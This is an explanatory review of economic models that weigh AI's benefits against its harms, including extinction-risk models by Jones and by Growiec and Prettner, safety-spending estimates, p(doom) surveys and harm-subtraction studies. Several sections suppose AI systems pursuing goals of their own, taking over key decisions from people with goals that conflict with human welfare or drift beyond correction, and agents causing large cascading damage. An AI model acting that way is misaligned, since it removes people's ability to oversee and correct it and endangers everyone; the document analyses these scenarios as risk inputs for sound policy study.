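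Limits on actions are easier to apply than limits on outcomes. A company of any size can fully obey a ban on reading its employees' emotions, but no company with 115 million users can guarantee that none of them will die. A ban still makes people give up some benefits, and lawmakers weigh those benefits when they write the exceptions. But they do so once, in public, and usually before anyone knows which company stands to gain or who would be hurt, whereas a company that weighs the same harm against its own product's benefits already knows who gains.

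## Models that weigh growth against catastrophe

Some AI researchers think AI could kill everyone, either because someone uses it to design a weapon such as an engineered virus or because a system more capable than people pursues goals of its own. Extinction would be so great a loss that even a small chance of it could turn an estimated net benefit into a net harm. A few economists have built models that weigh this chance against the growth AI might bring.

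### When to stop

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year of use carries a chance *δ* of extinction. If people survive *T* years of use, they keep their higher consumption for good. Society chooses the *T* that maximises

Expected welfare = e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *c* = today's consumption × e^(*gT*)

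The first term is the chance of surviving, and *u* is the utility function, which converts a year's consumption into well-being. Death has a utility of zero.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, one more year of use raises consumption by 10%. It also brings a 1% chance of losing life worth six times consumption, an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so society should keep using the AI. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should not use the AI at all.

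The cost rises as people get richer, because a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. With a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption (*g* divided by *δ*). The time this takes depends on *γ*, the curvature of the utility function:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* when *γ* = 1

The constant *ū* sets how much better life is than death. Jones chooses it so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption.

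| Curvature (*γ*) | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The curvature is the same quantity as η in the income weights described earlier. At 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend, Jones's equations give about 13 years of AI use and a 13% chance of extinction. Economists who agree about the technology could therefore disagree widely about when to stop, just because they use different values within the ordinary range.

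### Why wealth can't make up for much risk

If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if consumption rises tenfold. Utility never reaches 7 however much consumption grows, so growth would always add less than 1, while extinction would take away 6.

Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, just as a second coat is worth less than the first. An extra year of life keeps its value as people get richer, because they have more to enjoy in that year. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich people already are, so enough growth can justify almost any risk short of certain death.

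Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk. At a 2% yearly risk and a curvature of 2, the average American would want to stop at once, while someone with half the average consumption would want to continue for about five more years. Those years would raise that person's consumption by roughly 70% and carry a 10% risk of extinction. But everyone shares the risk, so neither person can choose only for themselves.

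### If AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
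|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, better medicine matters far more than unlimited wealth. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long people can expect to live. In a rough calculation using his discount rate of 1% a year and a death rate of 1% a year, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of today's utility. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of extinction would bring it back to 50, so society could accept up to that risk for the medical gain alone.

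The halved death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, is an assumption. Even if AI could bring medicine that effective, a society might be able to get it from specialised systems that carry much less risk. The more dangerous system should then be compared with those specialised ones, and most of the medical gain would cancel out because both would provide it.

### Four steps to catastrophe

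In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model more ways AI could go wrong. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Growiec and Prettner build it from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions from people (*p*₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃), and that goals that were good at first later go wrong and can't be corrected (*p*₄).

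p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

If each probability is 50%, the first path to disaster has a 12.5% chance and the second a 6.25% chance, for a total of about 19%. Humanity survives in the other outcomes, but only a takeover by an AI whose goals stay good brings explosive growth, because otherwise people making decisions at human speed would hold the economy back.

Growiec and Prettner then compare total discounted welfare with and without a takeover. In one of their main examples, the discount rate is 3%, and consumption grows by 30% a year after a successful takeover and 1.75% a year without one. If utility is logarithmic, society should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. The limit falls to 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001% at a curvature of 2. (The 0.28% figure is from the paper's table, which gives 0.0028 as a proportion; the text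 gives 0.0028%.)

They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only later. With a curvature of 1.5, society should accept this AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. They prefer curvatures above 1, in line with most estimates of how people treat risk. They conclude that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending much more on safety, and that society may do better without the technology if the risk can't be eliminated.

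The very low limits depend on an implausible value of life. Jones's constant *ū* ties his model to what people pay for safety, but Growiec and Prettner's utility function has no such constant. Their results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 units. Growiec and Prettner suggest reading a unit as the minimum a person needs to survive, but 47,000 looks more like an income in dollars. The first results column below is theirs, and the other two follow from their formulas.

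| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if that value were 6, as in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, 430 years of consumption comes to about $17 million. This values one year of life at more than the US government's figure for a whole life. With a more ordinary value of life, the acceptable risk is 8% or 16%, which is still below many experts' estimates of p(doom). Whether the technology should be refused then depends on whose estimate is right. The case for spending more on safety is more robust, because it also holds with ordinary values of life.

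### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

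In his main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of the removable portion. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with him. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

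The effect of spending is the input with the least evidence behind it. Jones assumes that the share of removable risk a year's GDP would eliminate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 99%, so the 8.1% average reflects the range he chose. If spending in the main example were one-fifth as effective, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Even then, a few cheap precautions could be worth taking, because the first dollars might do far more good than the rest, which the model doesn't allow for. The simulations are good evidence that large spending could be justified, but they can't show that any particular safety programme is worth its cost.

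### Where the probabilities come from

All of these models need a probability of catastrophe, which cannot be derived from past events. Jones calls the 1% and 2% in his first model "completely made up". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so each estimate reflects one person's judgement about how fast AI will advance, how hard it is to control and how well governments will respond.

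Estimates of p(doom) differ enormously. In Growiec and Prettner's list, the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton put it at below 0.01% and 50% respectively, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The forecasting site Metaculus puts the risk of near or total extinction by 2100 at 5%, and AI accounts for about three of those five percentage points. Its forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction, though, because they couldn't be rewarded if it happened.

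People also mean different things by "doom". Some count only extinction, while others include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Some estimate the risk this century, and others estimate the risk if very capable AI is built. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such AI and a 20% chance that it would then cause extinction could honestly answer either 10% or 20%.

Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 95% is about 48%, but the geometric average, which gives equal weight to proportional differences, is about 1%. With Jones's curvature of 2 and no medical gains, a figure of 48% would rule out the technology, while 1% would allow it.

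Both of the survey's medians are above the 4.9% limit for 10% growth without medical gains and far below the 29% limit with them. For someone who accepts a risk in that range and a curvature of 2, AI's effect on medicine matters more than whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

The probability of catastrophe and the growth forecast should also be based on the same kind of AI. As Jones points out, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. Combining Acemoglu's 0.66% productivity gain with Yudkowsky's 95% probability of catastrophe would weigh the benefits of an AI that helps with office tasks against the risks of one that can overpower humanity.

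### The weight of future people

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and they count for more if society discounts the future less. In Jones's second model, a lower discount rate can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, cutting the yearly discount rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. (The rate can be negative because the model subtracts the birth rate from people's impatience.)

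The 91% figure results from adding up well-being over everyone alive. If people live twice as long and births stay the same, the population eventually doubles, and so does total well-being. Jones notes that someone who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for that doubling. Anyone who cares more about humanity's survival than about the number of people alive would reject that risk. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think the first is worse.

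The case for safety spending depends less on future people. Jones leaves them out when he estimates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP. If he adds one future generation as large as the present population, the estimate rises to 29.5%.

Counting only people who are already alive can also favour taking large risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts this way in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise that to about 1,400 if it went well. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

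The 97% figure describes average life expectancy and is not a recommendation. A critic in *optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, objects that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply treats counting only existing people as one possible part of a more complex view, rather than as the correct view. The calculation also values the thousandth year of life as highly as the coming year, and many people would not risk their next 40 years for a 3% chance of 1,400.

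### What it would take to stop

Jones sets aside the question of how a society could shut down AI, and his models attach no cost to doing so. In practice, a government would need inspections and agreements with other countries, and some developers might continue in secret. Jones told Gilson that the race between AI companies is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company continues because it expects its rivals to continue even if it stops.

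The counterfactual baseline for one company's pause is a world in which its rivals carry on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if every company continues, 4.5% if one stops and close to zero if all stop. The first company to stop removes half a percentage point of risk, while a treaty that every company obeyed would remove almost all of it. An analyst who credits a single company's pause with removing the full 5% is using the wrong baseline, and so is a company that treats its own contribution as zero because the race would continue without it.

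If AI would save lives, delaying it also means more deaths. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. If a successful AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, and only existing people count, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% risk of catastrophe to below about 19.4%. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

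### When the worst cases dominate the sum

The models above include one catastrophe with a known probability. In 2009, in work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman considered a harder case, in which nobody knows how bad or how likely the worst outcomes are. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

Suppose there is a one-half chance of losing $1 billion, a one-quarter chance of losing $2 billion, a one-eighth chance of losing $4 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds $0.5 billion to the expected loss, so thirty of them add up to $15 billion, and the total keeps growing as the analyst adds worse cases. If the chances of the same losses were instead three-quarters, three-sixteenths, three sixty-fourths and so on, the total would never exceed $1.5 billion. A few years of ordinary losses could look much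 the same in both cases.

Weitzman showed that limited evidence can itself create a fat tail, because it can't rule out very bad outcomes. He combined this with a utility function in which the value of a little extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, society should give up almost everything to guard against the worst case, and ordinary costs and benefits hardly matter.

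The main reply, from William Nordhaus and others, is that losses have a limit. People can't lose more than everything they have, and they accept small risks of death for modest sums, so they don't treat death as an infinite loss. If losses are limited, the expected total is finite. Jones's models have such a limit because death always has a utility of zero.

This reply makes the sum possible to calculate, but the worst cases still matter. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. A 1 in 28,000 chance each year of losing them all would cancel the $172 billion surplus from generative AI. Nobody can measure a probability that small. AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and an equally small reduction in that risk would be worth just as much. An account would be lopsided if it included only the disasters AI might cause or only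 those it might prevent.

### Why yearly accounts leave catastrophe out

Most yearly accounts of AI draw on sales, surveys, meter readings and crime reports. These record what has happened, so they omit the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't, however likely it was. If the risk had been 1% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, there would still have been a 96% chance of no catastrophe. That none has happened so far is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is low, especially if the danger comes from future systems.

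It is also hard to assign the risk to a particular year or product. Research on a new model in 2026 might make a disaster in 2035 more likely, while a translation app that uses an existing model may add almost nothing to the danger. Dividing the total risk among all uses of AI would assign the app a share of a danger that would exist without it.

Accounts that leave out catastrophe can still compare ordinary harms and benefits over long periods. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) finds that damage from AI-induced warming would cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains if AI affects growth much as earlier information technology did, and about a quarter in another growth scenario. These estimates assume no new climate policy but allow for AI's help in adapting to warming. The remaining gain would be AI's net benefit only if climate damage were its only large harm.

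A positive total from such an account is therefore an estimate for a world without a catastrophe. It can help a hospital decide whether to buy an existing scanner program, because the purchase barely changes the risk of extinction. A company deciding whether to train a much more capable model can't rely on it, because the omitted risk may be the largest effect of that decision.

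## Studies that subtract harms from gains

Few studies put AI's gains and harms into one sum, and those that do usually subtract a single kind of harm. *Market Developments and the Impact of AI on Energy Demand* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund, subtracts the harm from carbon emissions. It estimates that AI will raise the growth of world output by 0.5 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2030. It also estimates that AI will add 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over the same period under current energy policies, or 1.3 billion if governments subsidise more wind and solar power.

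At $39 a tonne, those emissions do $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion of damage. That is 1.3% to 1.7% of the extra output, so the economists conclude that the gains are likely to outweigh the cost of the emissions.

### How the IMF gets its growth figure

Bogmans and colleagues derive the 0.5 points from forecasts that data centres' demand for power will grow by 10% to 22% a year, depending on the region, rather than from trials or studies of which tasks AI can do. In their model of the world economy, they raise the productivity of the information technology (IT) industry in the United States, China and Europe to match those forecasts. The model then calculates how a more productive IT industry affects output, prices and emissions everywhere else.

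The method therefore partly derives the benefit from the cost. If engineers halved the electricity that a chatbot needs, and people used it as much as before, forecasts of power demand would fall, and so would the productivity gain inferred from them. Yet users would be no worse off and the air would be cleaner. A data centre running models that nobody wants would raise both the forecasts and the inferred gain.

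The power forecasts also look high. In the model, AI raises electricity supply in the three regions by 907 TWh in 2030. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to use only 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. The model's figure includes electricity for the rest of a larger economy, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a model matched to the IEA's projection would probably show much less growth and much lower emissions, while the damage remained a percent or two of the gain. The ratio is stable because the gain and the damage rise and fall together, and this is a reason to trust it less.

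The method rightly counts gains and emissions from the same activities. The 1.7 billion tonnes include emissions from the extra activity that AI causes outside the IT industry, and the growth figure includes the output of that activity. This is partly why the total, about 340 million tonnes a year, is so much larger than the 67 million tonnes estimated above for AI-focused data centres in 2025.

If $66.3 billion in damage is 1.7% of the gain, as published, the gain is about $3.9 trillion. That looks like the extra output of 2030 alone. In a world economy of roughly $110 trillion, an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth a year would raise annual output by about $3 trillion by the fifth year and add $8 trillion or more over the five years. If the published gain does cover only 2030, the comparison sets five years of emissions against one year of gains, and the damage is closer to 0.8% of the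 five-year gain than to 1.7%.

### The carbon price that would cancel the gain

Dividing the $3.9 trillion gain by 1.7 billion tonnes of emissions gives a break-even carbon price of about $2,300 a tonne, at which the damage would equal the whole gain. The table, calculated here from the IMF's figures, also shows the result if the gain is ten times smaller and emissions stay the same.

| | Gain of $3.9 trillion | Gain of $390 billion |
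|---|---|---|
| Damage at $39 a tonne, as a share of the gain | 1.7% | 17% |
| Damage at $190 a tonne, as a share of the gain | 8.3% | 83% |
| Break-even carbon price | $2,300 | $230 |

Economists argue a great deal about the price of carbon, but no price in the usual range comes near $2,300. With the smaller gain, $190 a tonne almost reaches break-even. The size of the gain decides whether the carbon price matters at all, and it is also the input with the weakest evidence behind it. A tenfold error isn't far-fetched, since published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by that much, and the IMF's own earlier estimates ran from 0.1 to 0.8 points a year. (Holding emissions constant is harsh, because a smaller boom would burn less fuel. But companies could build the data centres and then find that the benefits disappoint.)

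The $39 figure is low for this purpose. It is the median of more than 1,800 published estimates, but a net account needs the average, because a small chance of very large damage still counts. If three equally credible estimates of the damage were $20, $39 and $400, the median would be $39 and the average $153.

Weighting gains and losses by income could reverse the result even where changing the carbon price can't. With the weighting strength that Freeman and Groom recommend, a dollar lost by someone on a tenth of the world's average income counts about 18 times, while a dollar gained by someone on three times the average counts about a quarter. If all the damage fell on the first group and all the gains went to the second, the $66.3 billion of damage would count as $1.2 trillion and the $3.9 trillion gain as $1.0 trillion. Real gains and losses are split far less sharply between rich and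 poor, and some published carbon prices already include income weights. Bogmans and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be uneven, but they count every dollar equally in their percentages.

Their sum also leaves out air pollution, fraud and every other harm except carbon, and it measures the benefit as GDP. Acemoglu points out that if AI models need more and more energy, producing that energy adds to GDP without making anyone better off.

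Comparing the IMF's two energy policies is more practical. Subsidising wind and solar prevents 0.4 billion tonnes of emissions, which is worth about $16 billion at $39 a tonne and $76 billion at $190. The subsidies cost governments between 0.3% and 0.6% of GDP, but part of that money is a transfer to power producers, so the $16 billion should instead be compared with the value of the extra resources that wind and solar use relative to the coal and gas they replace. A government could make that calculation without knowing whether the benefits of AI as a whole justify its emissions.

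### Revenue that makes people worse off

Carbon is a side effect of producing AI services. Acemoglu looks instead at services that are harmful in themselves, such as deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media and malicious computer attacks. His calculation amounts to

Welfare loss = revenue from harmful tasks as a share of GDP × harm per dollar of revenue = 2% × 0.36 = 0.72%

The 2% is based on revenue from social media and spending on the arms race between attackers and defenders in computer security. The 0.36 is $19 divided by $53. Both sums are averages from the experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues paid students to leave TikTok and Instagram. Acemoglu treats the $53 as the monthly revenue from one user and the $19 as the accompanying harm.

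He calls the exercise "very speculative", and each part of it has a problem. The revenue comes from industries that already existed, but a net account of new AI should count only the revenue that new AI adds. Counting the older algorithms behind social media feeds as AI would allow more of that revenue to be included, but the benefits of those algorithms would then have to be counted too.

The 2% also appears to be worldwide sales divided by American GDP. Two percent of American GDP was about $550 billion when he wrote, which looks closer to these industries' worldwide sales than to their American sales.

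The third problem makes the estimate too low. The $53 is what students wanted in return for quitting, and a free platform collects much less than its users would pay. If it earns $20 a month from someone who suffers $19 of harm, the harm per dollar of revenue is 0.95, instead of the 0.36 that comes from dividing by $53.

| Change to the calculation | Welfare loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72% |
| AI adds only a quarter of the revenue | 0.18% |
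| Half of the revenue comes from outside the United States | 0.36% |
| Platforms earn $20 a month per user instead of $53 | 1.9% |
| All three changes | 0.24% |

The alternative values are invented, but they show that the errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. The ratio has no clear connection to computer security. If attackers and defenders cancel each other out, society loses everything both sides spend, and the ratio should be 1, but if defenders prevent more damage than they cost, their spending is a benefit.

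*Contra Acemoglu on AI* and Cowen both object to comparing AI with social media. But Acemoglu applies the ratio only to activities he classifies as harmful, not to all uses of AI, so the better question is how much of AI's new revenue comes from those activities.

Subtracting the 0.72% loss from his 0.66% productivity gain doesn't establish that AI will leave Americans slightly worse off. Even so, productivity is the right gain to use, because the extra growth in his GDP estimates (which start at 0.93%) comes from investment that people pay for by consuming less.

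The subtraction gives −0.06%, or about $18 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. But it assumes that AI is responsible for all of the harmful revenue. If AI accounts for less than 92% of it, the result is positive. His more cautious estimate of the productivity gain, just under 0.53%, allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn and lowers that threshold to 74%. With all three changes in the table, there is a net gain of 0.42%. So the calculation is poor evidence that AI does net harm. It is still a good reason to look at what the revenue pays for, because harmful sales worth one or two percent of GDP could cancel a modest productivity gain.

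### Four scenarios from RAND

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, subtracts many harms at once but gives no dollar totals for them. Jackson argues that accidents are inevitable when companies connect AI agents to systems so complicated that nobody can foresee how failures will interact. The idea comes from Charles Perrow, who called such events "normal accidents" in his work on high-risk technologies.

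All four scenarios assume that advanced AI brings a large benefit to the world, but they differ in how much harm accidents, misuse and social disruption cause.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly small, local incidents | Large benefit |
| 2 | More frequent or larger incidents, some with lasting disruption | Small benefit |
| 3 | Frequent, large-scale damage that spreads between industries or countries | Small cost |
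| 4 | Near-catastrophic damage, short of global destruction | Large cost |

Jackson defines the scenarios partly by their net results, so those results are not findings about AI. He doesn't say how likely each scenario is, though he thinks the first is probably the best case, because the incidents so far have done modest harm, mostly to the people or firms that caused them.

One of his examples is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024, at an estimated cost of $13 billion. AI did not cause the crash, but an AI agent with access to the same machines could do similar damage. It would take 300 such events to cancel the $3.9 trillion gain in the IMF's comparison. Costs would therefore exceed benefits only if AI caused damage on a scale that no AI incident has yet approached, or if the benefit were far smaller than the IMF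 expects.

Jackson uses the scenarios to argue that a country or company that is good at limiting damage can overtake one that gets advanced AI first. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but has 5% lower costs. The value of this advantage depends on how close the costs are to the benefits. The next table uses invented numbers, with a benefit of 100 a year for each side and a five-year head start for the leader.

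| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years the runner-up needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 400 |

His illustration covers only the second and third scenarios, where costs and benefits are nearly equal and a small saving makes a big difference to the net benefit. In the first scenario, a 5% cost advantage would hardly matter against a five-year head start. The runner-up may also suffer from the leader's accidents while it waits. If this damage comes to 3 a year, the runner-up needs five years instead of two to catch up in the top row. The argument for investing in resilience is sound for a country that expects serious damage, but it doesn't establish whether a country should expect it.

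The paper leaves aside who within a country gains and who loses. In any of the four scenarios, the benefits could go to one part of the population and the damage to another.

### A list of costs to households

*The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a report from the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, is entirely about who bears AI's costs. It covers scams, mental health, health insurance, surveillance-based pricing, transport and electricity. Bharwani, Jones and colleagues accept that AI could in theory bring lower prices and better services, but argue that many early uses shift costs onto households. They don't subtract those costs from any estimate of what households gain.

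Its two largest figures are totals for whole social problems. Online scams and cybercrime cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, and mental illness costs the American economy $282 billion a year. Almost none of this combined $430 billion has been shown to be connected with AI, so subtracting it from the $172 billion consumer surplus from generative AI would give a misleading net loss of $258 billion.

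The $148 billion is about seven times the $20.9 billion of losses in complaints to the FBI, which fits the report's statement that six crimes go unreported for every one that victims report. If the total already includes unreported crimes, it shouldn't be scaled up again, yet Bharwani and colleagues cite the same ratio as a reason to think the true burden is higher than enforcement data show. Multiplying by seven also assumes that victims who don't report a crime lose as much as those who do, though someone who lost $50 is surely less likely to report it than someone who lost $50,000.

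Complaints that mention AI accounted for 4.3% of reported losses in 2025. The same share of $148 billion is $6.3 billion. AI caused only part of that if some victims would have lost their money anyway.

For mental illness, the report relies on correlations. One study it cites found that adults who use AI daily are 30% more likely to have at least moderate depression than adults who don't use it. AI might make people depressed, but people who are depressed or lonely might also spend more time with chatbots. The report also cites a rise of about 38% in families' spending on children's mental health over 11 years, but that period ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

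The size of a problem does not show how much of it AI causes. If AI caused 1% of the cost of mental illness (an invented share), that item would be $2.8 billion. Adding the $6.3 billion for scams would bring the total for the two items to about $9 billion instead of $430 billion. The true figure could be several times higher, or it could be lower if chatbots help some of the nearly one in five young people who ask them for mental health advice.

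Surveillance-based pricing mainly transfers money from customers to a company's owners. If an airline uses software to predict that a traveller is desperate to get home and charges her $130 instead of $100, the airline's owners gain the $30 she loses. Society loses only if the higher price keeps someone at home who would have paid more than the seat costs to provide, and it gains if the airline uses the software to offer a cheap seat to someone who could not otherwise have flown.

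An account can reasonably give standing only to households. The traveller's $30 then counts as a loss, and so does money stolen by a gang abroad. But most chatbot users also belong to households, as do many of the airline's shareholders, so their gains count too. Bharwani and colleagues make a reasonable case that other people are gaining at the expense of particular families. To show that households as a group are losing, they would need to estimate AI's share of each cost and subtract the total from the same households' gains from AI.

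### What wellbeing researchers think

Researchers can also ask experts for an overall judgement instead of subtracting harms from gains. In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, asked the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of wellbeing researchers, whether they agreed that "Advances in artificial intelligence since 2000 have, overall, improved human wellbeing". Of the 26 who answered, four agreed, five disagreed and 17 neither agreed nor disagreed.

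Their comments show that similar beliefs could lead to different answers. Martijn Hendriks thought that AI's benefits and drawbacks roughly balance, and he disagreed with the statement. Arthur Grimes thought the effects so far were trivial, and he chose the middle option. Others who chose it, such as David Blanchflower, saw little evidence either way, so the 17 neutral answers are not all estimates of zero.

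The panel members also interpreted the question differently. Most included the older algorithms that run social media feeds, and many of the complaints were about those. Conal Smith took the question to be about language models and knew of no strong evidence on them, but he was pessimistic about social media.

The choice of baseline was a problem here too. Paul Frijters disagreed partly because wellbeing has declined since 2010, as AI matured. He called this only an initial guess, and the decline is weak evidence because so much else changed over those years. Daniel Benjamin, the only member to agree completely, reasoned that AI has raised productivity and that higher output generally improves wellbeing. Frijters, Grimes and Gigi Foster would question whether higher output does so, since they think convenience matters much less to people than their relationships do.

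They disagree about what to measure. If AI saves a man an hour a week and he spends it alone on his phone, a survey of how much people value AI may show a benefit, while a survey of life satisfaction may show no change or a decline. Better data on time savings would not settle which survey to use.

The panel's answers are nearly two years old, and some members said they were guessing or were not experts on AI. The answers are a better guide to the evidence in early 2025 than to AI's effects now. The panel had clearer views on the survey's second question, whether strong government regulation is critical to making AI's future effects positive. Fourteen agreed, eight were neutral and four disagreed. Of the 17 who would not say whether AI had improved wellbeing, ten still took a position on regulation, seven in favour and three against.

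### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis, which also produces no total, starts from the cost of a measure and calculates how large the unknown benefit must be to match it. People can then argue about whether a benefit of that size is plausible. The $2,300 carbon price is a break-even figure, and so is Jones's $100,000 for each American, the most that removing a 1% risk of death would be worth.

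RAND has used this approach for AI safety. An October 2025 report, listed on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, considers what must be true for measures against AI risks to have benefits that justify their costs. Another RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, applies break-even analysis to a large research programme. According to a page on the public discussion site Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the study examines whether the investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

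The simplest version of such a calculation is

Share of the damage that the programme must prevent = cost of the programme ÷ damage expected without it

The table applies it to a programme that costs $10 billion. The dangers are invented, except for the $5 billion, which is Jackson's figure for what the CrowdStrike outage cost American firms. The last row values each American life at $14.2 million. The table leaves out discounting.

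| Danger without the programme | Expected damage in the United States | Share the programme must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| One $5 billion outage a year for ten years | $50 billion | 20% |
| A 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster | $100 billion | 10% |
| A 1% chance that everyone dies | $48 trillion | 0.02% |

Someone who expects nothing worse than outages must believe that the research would prevent one in five of them. That is a demanding claim, but it is specific enough for engineers to compare with what earlier software safety research achieved. For someone who takes the last row seriously, it is enough to believe that the research would remove about 1/4,800 of the risk.

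This can settle a decision even when people disagree about the risk. Suppose one official sees a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster and another sees a 10% chance. To justify its cost, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent all of the expected damage by the first official's estimate but only 1% by the second's, so they will probably disagree about it. For a $100 million programme, the thresholds fall to 1% and 0.01%, and both officials might approve it.

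The method can also show which assumptions deserve attention. Research that makes AI more reliable might pay for itself even if it prevented no disaster, because people would use AI for more things. Acemoglu's productivity gain would be worth about $200 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, and raising it by 5% for a single year would cover the $10 billion. But if the programme came with rules that delayed that gain by a month, the loss would be about $17 billion, more than the cost of the research. An analyst who saw this would spend less time on the research budget and more on whether the programme would cause delays.

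Break-even analysis cannot show that the programme will reach its threshold. That depends on what the research would discover and how much of that research companies would have done anyway. If companies would have made half the discoveries at their own expense, only the other half counts towards the programme's 20% or 10% threshold.

The method is least useful when the threshold is tiny. Supporters of almost any proposal could claim that it would remove one part in 4,800 of the risk of extinction, and nobody could check. The research could just as easily add that much risk, for instance by helping developers build powerful systems sooner. Nearly every programme would break even under the last row of the table, so officials who accept that row would have to compare programmes by how much risk each removes per dollar. That requires evidence about what safety research achieves.
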